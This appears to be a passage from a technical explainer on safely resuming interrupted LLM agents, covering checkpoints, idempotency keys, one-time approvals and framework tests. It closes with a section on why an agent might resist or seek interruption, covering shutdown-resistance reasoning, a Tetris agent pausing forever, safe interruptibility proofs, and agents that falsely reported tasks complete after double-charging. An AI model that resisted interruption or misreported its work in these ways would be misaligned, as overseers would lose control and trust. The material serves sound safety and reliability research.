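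Zhang and Liu turn this into a contract that a recovery system can meet or break. Let B be the set of saved states. After a failure, the system works out three things:

- s, the newest state in B.
- ℓ, the newest state in B that current evidence and policy support using.
- P, the set of permitted pairs (b, r), in which b is a supported state and r is an action, such as retrying or replanning, that the policy allows from b after this failure.

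In the document example, s is the failed edit and ℓ is the approved version. The system then either grants one pair from P or withholds permission to continue, in which case it stops or asks a person. It can grant a supported state other than ℓ if that state suits the task better.

Whether a checkpoint is supported depends on conditions at the time of failure, so a harness can't decide this when it saves the checkpoint. By the time of the failure, an approval may have expired, or new evidence may have contradicted it. The state and the action must be judged together because a sound state doesn't make every action safe. For example, the approved document may be fine, but the failed tool call may have changed something elsewhere, and the policy may then forbid a retry from any state. In other cases the policy requires the system to continue, so a system that always stops to ask would violate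 the contract.

An agent booking Alice's trip could have two checkpoints, A and B. It saved A after the flight payment, and the airline confirms the booking reference stored there. B is later and includes a hotel chosen under a budget that no longer applies. The agent should resume from A and search for hotels again.

### How a good result can hide a bad start

Zhang and Liu compared a controller that restores the newest checkpoint with one that restores the newest approved checkpoint. In four scripted challenges, the rules excluded the newest checkpoint, either because it had failed validation or because the policy rejected it even though it had not failed.

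A repeat of the test used real files in 20 matched pairs. A language model rewrote an approved document with instructions to leave out something required, such as a heading or a citation. Both controllers received the same faulty rewrite before a simulated timeout interrupted the work. Each controller restored a version of the document, and the model repaired it.

| Test | Controller restores | Chose the approved version | Restored its choice exactly | Final result passed |
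|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four scripted challenges | Newest saved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Four scripted challenges | Newest approved | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 20 file pairs | Newest saved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 20 file pairs | Newest approved | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The third column differs by design, since each controller followed its own rule. The other two columns are identical, so a tester who checked only whether the files were restored intact and the final document passed would conclude that both controllers worked.

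A document can pass the final check and still contain errors from the version the agent started from, because the check detects only the errors it tests for. In the file experiment, it tested for an exact piece of text. If the rejected version had also contained a wrong figure in another paragraph, the agent could have restored the heading, left the wrong figure in place, and still passed the check.

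Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, found this happening with errors that nobody planted. They collected 129 checkpoints saved just after an agent had made a mistake in a simulated environment, then had 12 models continue from them. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, 84 continuations completed the task, but 40 of those left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment.

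Models also rarely repaired the errors they inherited. The best, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with a repair plan. Those figures include errors with no known fix. Among errors with a known fix, the best model recovered in 54% of cases with a plan, in the two environments where all 12 models ran. Across all models, 28 of 1,437 unaided runs corrected the error. This rose to 33 when the model was told that an error existed, stayed at 33 when it was told where the error was, and reached 151 when it was given a repair plan. Resuming from a doubtful checkpoint and relying on the model to repair it is therefore a large risk, even if the harness warns the model first.

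Zhang and Liu also tested whether a controller can refuse to continue. They built 18 cases in matched groups of three. In one case of each group the controller had to continue, in another all the supporting evidence had expired, and in the third a good checkpoint existed but an unresolved external effect ruled out continuing. Over two runs of each case, the controller made all 36 decisions correctly, allowing continuation in 12 and refusing it in 24.

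Zhang and Liu supplied the validators and policies in all these tests. The results show that software can follow such rules, which isn't very surprising, but not where good rules come from. A validator can check a document for a heading, but somebody has to decide whether a three-week-old approval for Alice's trip still counts, and whether a $20 rise in the hotel price needs a new one.

### Going back on purpose

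An agent may also need to return to an earlier state without having been interrupted, because its current approach has failed. *AgentRewind*, which saves paired snapshots of the conversation and files, gives the agent two extra tools for this. One lists earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The other restores a chosen checkpoint and then adds a note about what went wrong. The system loads earlier tool results from its log instead of running the tools again.

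Its developers tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that share one workspace. After each submission, a checker described the first unmet requirement, and a run ended in failure after five consecutive submissions that failed on the same one. They also ran it on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Success rates were as follows:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4, 82 tasks | GPT-5.4 mini, 82 tasks | GPT-5.4, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
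|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Return to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

One case shows why rewinding can work better than continuing or restarting. An agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave untouched. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. When the agent continued, it recreated the files, but their contents didn't match the originals. When it restarted, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 restarts met every requirement. When it rewound to just before the catalogue step, it kept the repairs and finished the task.

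Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers rewound the conversation but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it carried on without restoring anything. The rewound conversation no longer recorded changes that were still on disk. When they left out the note about the failed attempt, the success rate was 51.2%, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes. Rewinding the files but not the conversation gave a higher rate, 65.9%.

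The 82 tasks probably make the method look better than it is. The same team built both, and many of the tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, although every task has a solution that needs no rewinding. On Terminal-Bench, the method's gain over continuing was only 4.4 percentage points. The agent also had a checker to detect when something was wrong, which an agent that books travel usually won't have.

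AgentRewind leaves the choice of checkpoint to the model. The model can therefore return to a state that a policy would exclude, so it would be safer to list only checkpoints that pass a test like Zhang and Liu's. A checkpoint from ten minutes ago is also a much safer choice than one from last month, because rewinding restores the old files but doesn't reverse any price changes since then.

### Resume or restart?

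Restarting avoids stale work, but the agent has to repeat everything it had done. In Zhang and Liu's scripted tests, where a single failure came at step 2, 4 or 8, restarting took 2, 4 or 8 more actions than an uninterrupted run. Restoring a checkpoint took one extra action in every case.

A simple calculation shows when the time saved by resuming is worth the risk. Suppose an agent is compiling a report for Alice. It has done 60 minutes of work and has another 60 minutes of work to do. Checking whether the saved work is still valid takes 5 minutes. Let p be the probability that the saved work is still valid, and assume for now the check is always right.

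- If the agent restarts, it needs 120 minutes.
- If it checks and the work is valid, it needs 5 + 60 = 65 minutes.
- If it checks and the work is stale, it has to start again and needs 5 + 120 = 125 minutes.

Checking first takes 65p + 125(1 − p) = 125 − 60p minutes on average. This is less than 120 when p is more than 5/60, or about 8%. In general, checking first is faster on average when p exceeds the check time divided by the time already spent. The remaining work doesn't affect this threshold, since the agent has to do it either way.

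So an agent should usually check its saved work before discarding it, even when it expects the work to be stale. It should usually check before continuing, too. If it continues without checking and discovers only at the end that the work was stale, it needs 180 minutes in all. With these figures, checking before continuing saves time on average unless the agent is more than about 92% sure the work is valid.

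The 8% figure depends on the check catching every problem. Let D be the time already spent, c the time for the check, m the chance that the check misses stale work, and H the cost, in minutes, of finishing a task on a stale basis. Resuming then beats restarting when

p > 1 − (D − c)/((1 − m)D + mH)

If the agent finds the mistake at the end and redoes the report, H is 120. If Alice has already sent the report to a client, the damage might be equivalent to ten hours of work, or 600 minutes. The required chance that the saved work is valid then rises as follows:

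| Stale work the check misses | Mistake costs a full redo | Mistake costs ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 13% | 37% |
| 20% | 24% | 67% |
| 50% | 39% | 83% |
| All | 54% | 91% |

When a mistake has serious consequences, even a check that misses one stale case in twenty more than quadruples the threshold. The experiments on stale information suggest that many checks miss far more. If Kadu and colleagues' clinic task is a rough guide, an agent that only gets a reminder misses 14 cases in 16, which puts the threshold at 51% when a mistake forces a full redo. Showing the agent the current value lowers the threshold to 14%. A check can also reject work that was fine, as a 24-hour age limit often would, and each such error takes the agent an unnecessary hour.

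The agent can usually resume from an earlier checkpoint instead of restarting. Suppose it also has one from 40 minutes into the task that is certainly sound. If a reliable check shows that the newest state is invalid, the agent can go back to the earlier one and finish in 5 + 20 + 60 = 85 minutes. This is faster than restarting, however unlikely the newest state is to be valid, which is another reason to keep more than one checkpoint.

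The comparison so far considers only the time lost by starting again, which is reasonable when the task is writing a report. Restarting Alice's trip from step 1 would also repeat its external effects, including the $500 payment, so the case for resuming from a verified state is stronger for her trip than it would be based on time alone.

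## Preventing repeated actions and reused approvals

An agent can resume from a sound checkpoint and still pay for something twice, because making a payment and recording it are separate events.

### The gap between an effect and its record

To buy the flight, the agent sends a request, the airline takes the money, and the agent saves the result. A crash can come at any point in this sequence:

| Moment of the crash | Money taken | Saved state | Right next step |
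|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the request | $0 | Payment due | Pay for the flight |
| After the airline takes the money, before the agent saves the result | $500 | Payment due | Reserve the hotel |
| After the agent saves the result | $500 | Payment made | Reserve the hotel |

The saved state is the same whether the agent crashed just before sending the request or just after the airline took the money, but the agent should send the request only in the first case. Saving more often shortens the period in which a crash causes this ambiguity but can't eliminate it, because the airline's system and the agent's disk can't update at the same instant.

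The same problem can arise without a crash. If the airline's reply never arrives, the agent sees only a timeout. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, warns that getting the connection back doesn't tell you whether the original request succeeded.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three ways an agent can go wrong when it doesn't know whether a payment went through. It can send the request again and pay twice, assume that the payment succeeded and leave Alice without a ticket, or request a refund for a payment that never happened. Databases that share a transaction run a recovery protocol that eventually determines the outcome. An airline's booking tool runs no such protocol with Alice's agent, so the agent can't learn the outcome unless the tool offers a way to check.

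Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often current models repeat an action in this position. Nine models did ordinary office jobs, such as billing customers and announcing a release, on simulated services that sometimes failed partway through a request. The instructions told them to carry out every action exactly once. Six frontier models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action at these rates:

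| What went wrong | What the agent saw | Episodes with a repeated action |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply never arrived | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

Frontier models usually checked before retrying, which helped them avoid repeating actions when a check could reveal what had happened. Two weaker models repeated the action in 18% of cases even after a simple lost reply. When Li removed the instruction for six of the models, repeats rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve.

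The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where it repeated an action. Alice would probably learn about the second charge from her card statement.

### Recording the intent and a key

The extra save just before a payment should include an entry such as "paying $500 for the flight, result unknown", so that a restarted agent has a record that the payment may or may not have gone through.

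The entry should include an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with the request so that the receiver carries it out only once. If the agent sends the request again with the same key, the airline recognises the key and returns the original result. Li proves that this is enough to make the request take effect exactly once, if the service honours keys. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including any that the network delayed or delivered twice, so at most one copy takes effect. The agent keeps sending the request until it gets an answer, so at least one copy takes effect.

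However, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, after which it treats a request with that key as new. The company advises retrying with the same key and details for the first 24 hours, then stopping and finding out what happened. If Alice's trip has been on hold for three weeks, retrying the flight payment with its old key could charge her again.

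Li also tested what would happen if every service accepted keys. Agents used them in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall rate of repeated actions fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining repeats came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the end. A harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and attaching it to every attempt.

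The harness also has to control any automatic retries in the software beneath it. When Li added the kind of silent retry that many client libraries perform by default, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retry repeated the action before any error reached the model.

Many services don't accept keys, but some requests are safe to repeat anyway. Repeating a request to set a ticket's status to "resolved" has the same result as sending it once. A service can also make a change only if the current state allows it. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested a request to move a case from one stage to the next, and the service rejected every repeat because the case had already left the first stage. A repeated request to buy a flight could buy it twice unless the airline has built in similar protection.

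### Asking before trying again

If the agent can't rely on a key, it should ask the service what happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put this check into a wrapper around each tool. After a timeout, the wrapper looks up the current state and gets one of three answers:

- **Done.** The wrapper reports success to the agent.
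- **Not done.** It sends the request again, with the same key.
- **Unknown.** It waits and checks again, up to a limit.

The check has to cover everything the action was supposed to achieve. In one of their tasks, an invoice record could exist with some of its fields missing, so checking only that the record existed would have counted a partial result as complete. The method's main drawback is that someone has to write such a check for each kind of action.

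Xu tested keys and checks separately. The full system recorded each action before sending it, attached a key, and checked unfinished actions with the service after a crash. Xu crashed the system at chosen points and compared the results with an independent log of what the service had done. Across 200 crashes and repeated deliveries, the full system repeated no actions, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

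With only the check switched off, the system still repeated no actions. But in all 100 crashes that came after the action and before it was recorded, the system couldn't tell whether the action had happened. In Alice's case, the key would keep her from paying twice, but the agent wouldn't know whether to go on to the hotel. It could find out if the service returned the original result for a repeated key, but only for as long as the service stored the key.

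This protection slowed the system to about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. On the slower of two machines, it processed three actions a second, which is enough for booking a trip. The system also did not mark an action as complete unless it could save evidence of that action. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions were left for a person to resolve.

Checking has a more basic limit, because the original request may still be on its way. Suppose that an agent always finishes the job within time T if its first request was lost, and that a completed payment takes time λ to appear in the airline's list. Li proves that if the first request is delayed by more than T + λ, the agent will pay twice:

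1. If the first request was lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending another, which it does within T.
2. If the first request is merely delayed, every check the agent makes in that time gives the same answer as if it had been lost.
3. The agent therefore sends another request in that case too, and both take effect.

For example, if the agent retries within five minutes and the list is one minute behind, any request delayed by more than six minutes leads to a second charge. A more capable model can't avoid this, because it has no evidence when it retries that the original request will still go through.

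Waiting works if the longest possible delay is known. When every delayed request in Li's tests arrived after 90 seconds, assuming a limit of two minutes led to the right result in 99% of episodes, compared with 43% for a limit of one minute. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even assuming a limit of an hour led to the right result in only 84% of episodes, and the average task took 50 minutes. With keys that the harness attached automatically, 94% of episodes had the right result and the average task took a minute and a half.

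Frontier models repeated 31% of actions when their only check was a list that was slow to update, but only 13% when they had no list. Without a list, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had really happened.

Putting this together, a restarted agent that finds an unfinished payment in its log could proceed as follows:

1. If the log contains a result, use that result and don't contact the airline.
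2. If the airline accepts keys and the key is still valid, send the stored request again with the same key.
3. Otherwise, look up the booking. If it exists, record it and move on.
4. If the booking is missing and the first request could still arrive, wait until it no longer can, or ask Alice.

### When the model rewrites its request

Ordinary software sends the same request when it retries, because the same code runs on the same data. A language model writes the request again from scratch, and small differences can stop the system from recognizing the duplicate.

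*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a random reference number and completes the transfer, but crashes soon afterwards. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model tries again with a different reference number. The bank has never seen that number, so it sends Bob another $500. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

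They reproduced this in Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 restored runs made the transfer twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Setting the model's randomness to zero wouldn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. The trials show that the failure is easy to produce, but ten runs of one scenario aren't enough to estimate how often it happens in practice.

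A survey in the same paper suggests that the problem is widespread. Zheng and colleagues looked at 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of problems with tool calls' side effects in all of them, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen only once. These reports don't show how often such failures occur, and some of the problems had causes other than a rewritten request.

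Li's agents, by contrast, changed the key only twice in 434 retries of a delayed request that had originally carried one. The difference is probably that their conversation still contained the first attempt, so they could copy the key, while an agent restored to a point before the transfer has no key to copy.

A key computed from the request has the same weakness. Mansoor and colleagues derive theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the approximate time, so the key changes if a restored model adds a word to the payment note. Xu's key also depends on the contents. Xu's experiment replayed model responses captured beforehand, so the perfect score doesn't cover rewritten requests.

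The harness should tie the idempotency key to the step in the plan, with a name such as "TR-118, step 3, flight payment", and store it where a restore won't remove it. If the model then submits a different amount under the same key, a service such as Stripe returns an error, which at least exposes the change.

### Replay or fork

A log of results prevents repeated actions only if the harness checks it before acting. Khan killed a LangGraph workflow just after it saved the result of a completed task, then resumed it in a new process. LangGraph ran the task again. Alice could therefore be charged twice for her flight even if the crash came at the safest of the three points, after the payment was taken and the result was saved to disk.

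ACRFence is also the name of the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, it would compare each new request with the log and choose between two responses:

- **Replay.** If the request means the same as a logged one, the system returns the recorded result without acting again.
- **Fork.** If the request differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, the system blocks it, shows the agent what happened before, and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch.

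If a restored agent asks for Alice's original flight under a new reference number, it should get the existing booking. If it asks for a later flight, that may be a sensible change of plan, but someone has to decide on it knowing that she already has a ticket, which the agent may need to cancel.

A second language model would decide whether two requests mean the same thing, ignoring details such as timestamps. Developers would not have to write rules for every tool, but the second model can be wrong. If Alice's colleague needs an identical ticket, the model might treat the request as a repeat and return Alice's booking reference, leaving the colleague without a seat. Zheng and colleagues have neither built nor evaluated the system, so nobody knows how often it would make such mistakes.

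Keys tied to steps would handle many cases without a second model. If the step, payee and amount all match, ordinary code can return the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the step matches but the details don't, the code can stop for confirmation. A model may still be useful where the plan exists only as loose text.

### Approvals that work only once

Restoring a checkpoint can lead an agent to reuse an approval as well as repeat a payment. The record of Alice's trip lists her approval as "one flight at up to $500, now used". If the harness restores a checkpoint from just before the payment, the record shows the approval as unused again, and the agent has no memory of using it.

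Whether a restored agent can reuse an approval depends on the service that receives it. Zheng and colleagues tested a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine, and it accepted a used one in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt, because restoring the agent didn't change the list.

The record of approvals must be stored where restoring a checkpoint cannot rewind it. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, apply this to an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored files alone would show no approval or payment, so the agent might ask for a second approval or pay a second supplier.

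In this design, the software running the agent keeps a record that the agent can't alter. When a restored agent reaches the approval step again, the software reuses the existing approval. When the agent tries to pay the second supplier, the software can refuse, because its record shows an earlier authorised payment.

The record also has to link each request to the action it refers to. "Approve the laptop" could be a repeat of the old request or a new request for a second laptop. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with identical requests, actions and approvals can require opposite decisions if the links between them differ. For Alice's trip, the record should name the step in the plan that the approval covers and the payment that used it, not just say that "Alice approved a flight".

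### Six properties of a reliable resume

Framework documentation disagrees about what a resume repeats, as Khan's comparison of CrewAI and LlamaIndex showed. Khan proposes six properties that any framework could meet and any developer could test:

| Property | Meaning | What could go wrong for Alice without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the recorded point, with the recorded state | The hotel search starts without her arrival date |
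| Effect exactly-once | No external effect repeats within a branch, whatever crashes or resumes occur | She pays for the flight twice |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately reopens a decision and answers differently, the new branch follows the new answer | She changes "yes" to "no", and the agent books anyway |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save a malformed state | The agent saves a blank hotel limit and fails when it next needs the number |
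| Consume-once | One approval counts once, and a stray second copy does nothing | A double click on "approve" buys two tickets |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from the same record make the same decisions about what to skip | Whether she pays again depends on chance |

Effect exactly-once requires only that each effect happen at most once, so a framework that never resumed anything would satisfy it. Khan therefore adds a requirement that the work eventually finishes.

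Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose Alice has approved the flight and the agent has bought it, and then a second "yes" arrives for the same decision. The agent must do nothing if this is a copy that the network delivered late, but it must carry out the step again if Alice is deliberately reopening the decision to start a second branch.

If the two messages are identical, the software can't tell them apart and must respond to both in the same way. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the software acts with probability p, it is right with probability p when Alice wants a fork and 1 − p when the message is a stray copy. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the software is wrong at least half the time.

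The solution is to mark forks, for instance with a request number or a "new branch" flag. Khan makes this a requirement on the interface, because the framework can't recover information that the message doesn't contain. LangGraph's documentation describes the same form of resume request as both creating a new branch and replaying an old one, so developers can't be sure which will happen.

### What five frameworks do

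Khan tested five frameworks with small programs that crashed or resumed at set points, and counted the external effects in a separate log. The results were as follows, though not every property was testable in every framework:

| Framework | Result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeats nothing after a planned pause, but repeats completed work after a crash. Ignores a changed answer on a fork and saves malformed state without warning |
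| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passes every property tested if the developer splits the pause across two steps. With its usual waiting command, it repeats earlier work in the step, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeats completed work when it restores a checkpoint, although its documentation says it won't |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Repeats nothing on a restore and rejects malformed state, in a narrower set of tests |
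| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeats nothing, but can't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step |

Each framework behaved differently, so moving a payment workflow from one to another can cause a double charge even if its logic stays the same.

The CrewAI failure is especially hard to notice. After the crash and restore, the completed step ran a second time, but the program's running total still came to the expected 11 because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the starting values. In Alice's case, the agent's budget would show one flight even though her card had been charged for two.

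LangGraph's handling of forks matters more for oversight, because if a person went back to an approval to refuse it, the agent would still go ahead. The test program answered a pending decision with "true", then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "false". LangGraph saved the second answer but acted on the first. The same thing happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models.

### One approval, sixteen actions

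LangGraph correctly handles a second approval that arrives after the run has finished. But when two processes resumed the same paused run at the same moment, the approved action happened twice in all ten trials. This can occur by accident, for example if a web page sends Alice's click twice and two servers each receive a copy.

Khan then increased the number of processes. When 16 resumed at once, one approval led to 16 actions in all ten trials and with both databases tested. Across 400 trials with 2 to 16 processes, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400.

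The cause is a delay between reading an approval and marking it as used. Each process sees that the approval is unused and starts the approved step, and LangGraph doesn't durably record the approval as used until that step is over. The longer the step takes, the longer the approval stays open to reuse. With four processes, where 25% would mean that exactly one had acted, these shares went ahead with the action:

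| Length of the approved step | All at once | Spread over 0.5 seconds | Spread over 1 second | Spread over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A step that calls a language model before paying could easily take ten seconds, long enough for a second click. LangGraph's saved state afterwards contains only one branch, so it omits the extra payments.

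Khan built a repair called REMIT, a layer between LangGraph and its database. In an early version, each process had to claim the approval when it saved its answer. This failed because LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is already running, so a process was refused only after it had made the payment. In the working version, a process claims the approval earlier, when it reads the paused state. The database allows only one claim, and every other process gets an error before it can act. With this version, the action happened once in each of the ten trials with each database, and also when the two processes ran on different machines. REMIT also makes LangGraph follow a changed answer on a fork and reject malformed state.

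The repair for simultaneous resumes is off by default because LangGraph uses the same operation to resume a run and to inspect it. With the repair on, inspecting a paused run would use up its approval unless the request is marked as an inspection. The repair also needs all the processes to share one database, and Khan hasn't tested it when the network between them fails. The formal proofs cover only REMIT's central decision rules.

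Claiming an approval still leaves a smaller version of the original problem. If the process crashes just after claiming Alice's approval, the claim doesn't show whether the payment went out. The agent still needs an idempotency key to retry safely, or an answer from the airline about whether it received the payment.

Developers can instead build on a durable-execution engine, which is software designed to carry programs through crashes. Khan ran the same kind of workload on one called DBOS, and it passed every test Khan tried. DBOS has two markers that LangGraph lacks: an explicit command for starting a fork and a key that can accompany each incoming message. It took roughly three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but that delay hardly matters when a person has spent ten minutes deciding. DBOS protects only its own records, so the developer still has to put a key on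 the request to the airline.

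## Keeping the agent from resisting or seeking interruption

Idempotency keys, logs and one-time approvals make it safe for Alice to pause and restart her agent, but they don't make the agent willing to stop. An agent that picks actions by how well they serve its goal can compare continuing with stopping, just as it compares two hotels, and will often find that continuing serves the goal better.

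*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the agent's criterion favours continuing when the expected value of continuing, given everything that has happened so far, exceeds that of accepting the interruption. This is much like the options rule for switching tasks, applied to the agent's own operation. Stopping can still have the higher expected value, for example if the task is complete or another system will take over. An agent that would do better by continuing can resist only if it also has some action that affects the interruption, such as ignoring a message or disabling the program that delivers the stop signal.

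### What a pause costs the agent

In an example with made-up numbers, an agent maximises discounted reward, so a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the plan earns a single reward, R, in 20 steps.

| What happens | Value to the agent now | Loss compared with continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent continues | 0.99²⁰R = 0.82R | None |
| A 30-step pause, certain to end | 0.99⁵⁰R = 0.61R | 0.21R |
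| A 30-step pause, with a 50% chance of never resuming | 0.30R | 0.52R |
| A 30-step pause, with a deadline at step 40 | 0 | 0.82R |
| Permanent shutdown | 0 | 0.82R |

The last column gives the most the agent would sacrifice to avoid each interruption. Reliable resumption cuts that amount by about three-quarters, but if the agent could ignore the order to pause by sacrificing 0.1R, it would still do so. With the deadline, the agent has as much reason to resist a pause as a shutdown.

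In this example, the agent loses value from the pause partly because discounting continues while the agent is off. If the developer discounted only the steps on which the agent runs, it would lose nothing from a pause with no deadline. A good record also reduces the loss. If the agent's goal is that Alice has a booked trip, and a fresh copy could finish the booking from the log, even permanently shutting down the original would only delay the booking.

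Overseers often pause an agent to change its plan, which changes the calculation. Suppose the edited plan would deliver only a fifth of R by the agent's current standard. The pause is then worth 0.12R, even if the agent is certain to resume. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Corrigibility* that an agent usually serves its current goal better by continuing to pursue it, which gives the agent a reason to resist changes to that goal. The agent will judge the edit by its current goal, which may be the one the overseers are trying to correct.

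An edit can also make the agent seek a pause. If the current plan has only a 50% chance of working and the overseers would fix it, continuing is worth 0.41R and pausing 0.61R. This may be harmless if the agent asks for help, but less so if it causes trouble to get attention. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever so that it wouldn't lose.

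Some arguments about shutdown apply less to pauses. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses one from Turner and colleagues, in which an agent can enter either of two rooms or a state of permanent shutdown. Agents tend to avoid states they can't leave, because these rule out everything else they might do. Permanent shutdown is such a state, but a pause isn't, provided somebody ends it.

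Reliable resumption would do little to stop an agent from resisting interruption if it values staying on for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way this could arise. If people want the agent to shut down, but it mistakenly treats each step towards shutdown as rewarding in itself, it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting those rewards.

### Learning as if interruptions will never come again

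An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruption without reasoning about it. Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time the robot spends getting outside. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers think the outdoor work matters more.

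The trouble is that the robot learns about the person's interventions as if they were part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Their scheme has three parts:

- **An initiation function, I.** This indicates whether to interrupt the agent, given its history so far. The trigger might be a signal from a remote control or the edge of a cliff.
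- **An interruption policy, π_INT.** The agent follows this policy while interrupted. It might stop moving or step back from the cliff.
- **A limit, θ.** This is the probability that the agent obeys once the signal has arrived.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a after history h is

θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h)

Safe interruptibility is defined by how well the agent would do if interruptions stopped after a long history that included them. The ordinary policy π is safely interruptible if its expected future reward in that case approaches that of the best possible policy as the history grows. This must hold for any initiation function and any interruption policy, for some sequence of θ that rises towards 1. The agent therefore obeys interruptions more and more reliably, but learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again.

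Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

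Suppose that once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Interruptions force it to stop half the time, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 because it uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the actions the robot actually takes, so its value averages 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa isn't. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing the next action in its update, a′, from the ordinary policy instead of using the forced action.

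They also show that planning for interruptions can lead an agent to avoid them. In one example, an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 on every step by staying where nobody will interrupt it, or 1 on every step along a route where an operator may interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and the route is worth 2 if the agent is never interrupted. If the agent obeys interruptions at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so the best plan is to stay. An agent built from a language model could be in this position, because its instructions may tell it that a user can interrupt.

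The guarantee has several limits:

- **Obedience rises slowly.** The agent has to explore even if somebody tries to interrupt it at every step. One sequence that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of signals after a million steps. A smaller c makes it more obedient but slows its exploration.
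- **The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require that the agent can get from any state to any other.** A deleted inbox or a spent $500 may break this condition.
- **The interruption has to take the form of a forced action.** If a person picks up the robot and carries it away, as in the original story, Q-learning will learn to avoid that too.
- **The result may not extend to every learning method.** Orseau and Armstrong single out policy search, which adjusts the agent's behaviour directly, as an open case. Developers commonly train language-model agents with methods of this kind.

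The definition covers pauses, since it assumes that the agent carries on after each interruption. But an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare, so it won't save a resume point or tell the travel office that the trip is on hold. Orseau and Armstrong say that an agent that knows it will be off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night should arrange its work so that the break does little damage, and that this "may require a completely different solution". In practice, the harness can keep the record, so the agent doesn't need a motive to do so.

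### Several agents learning together

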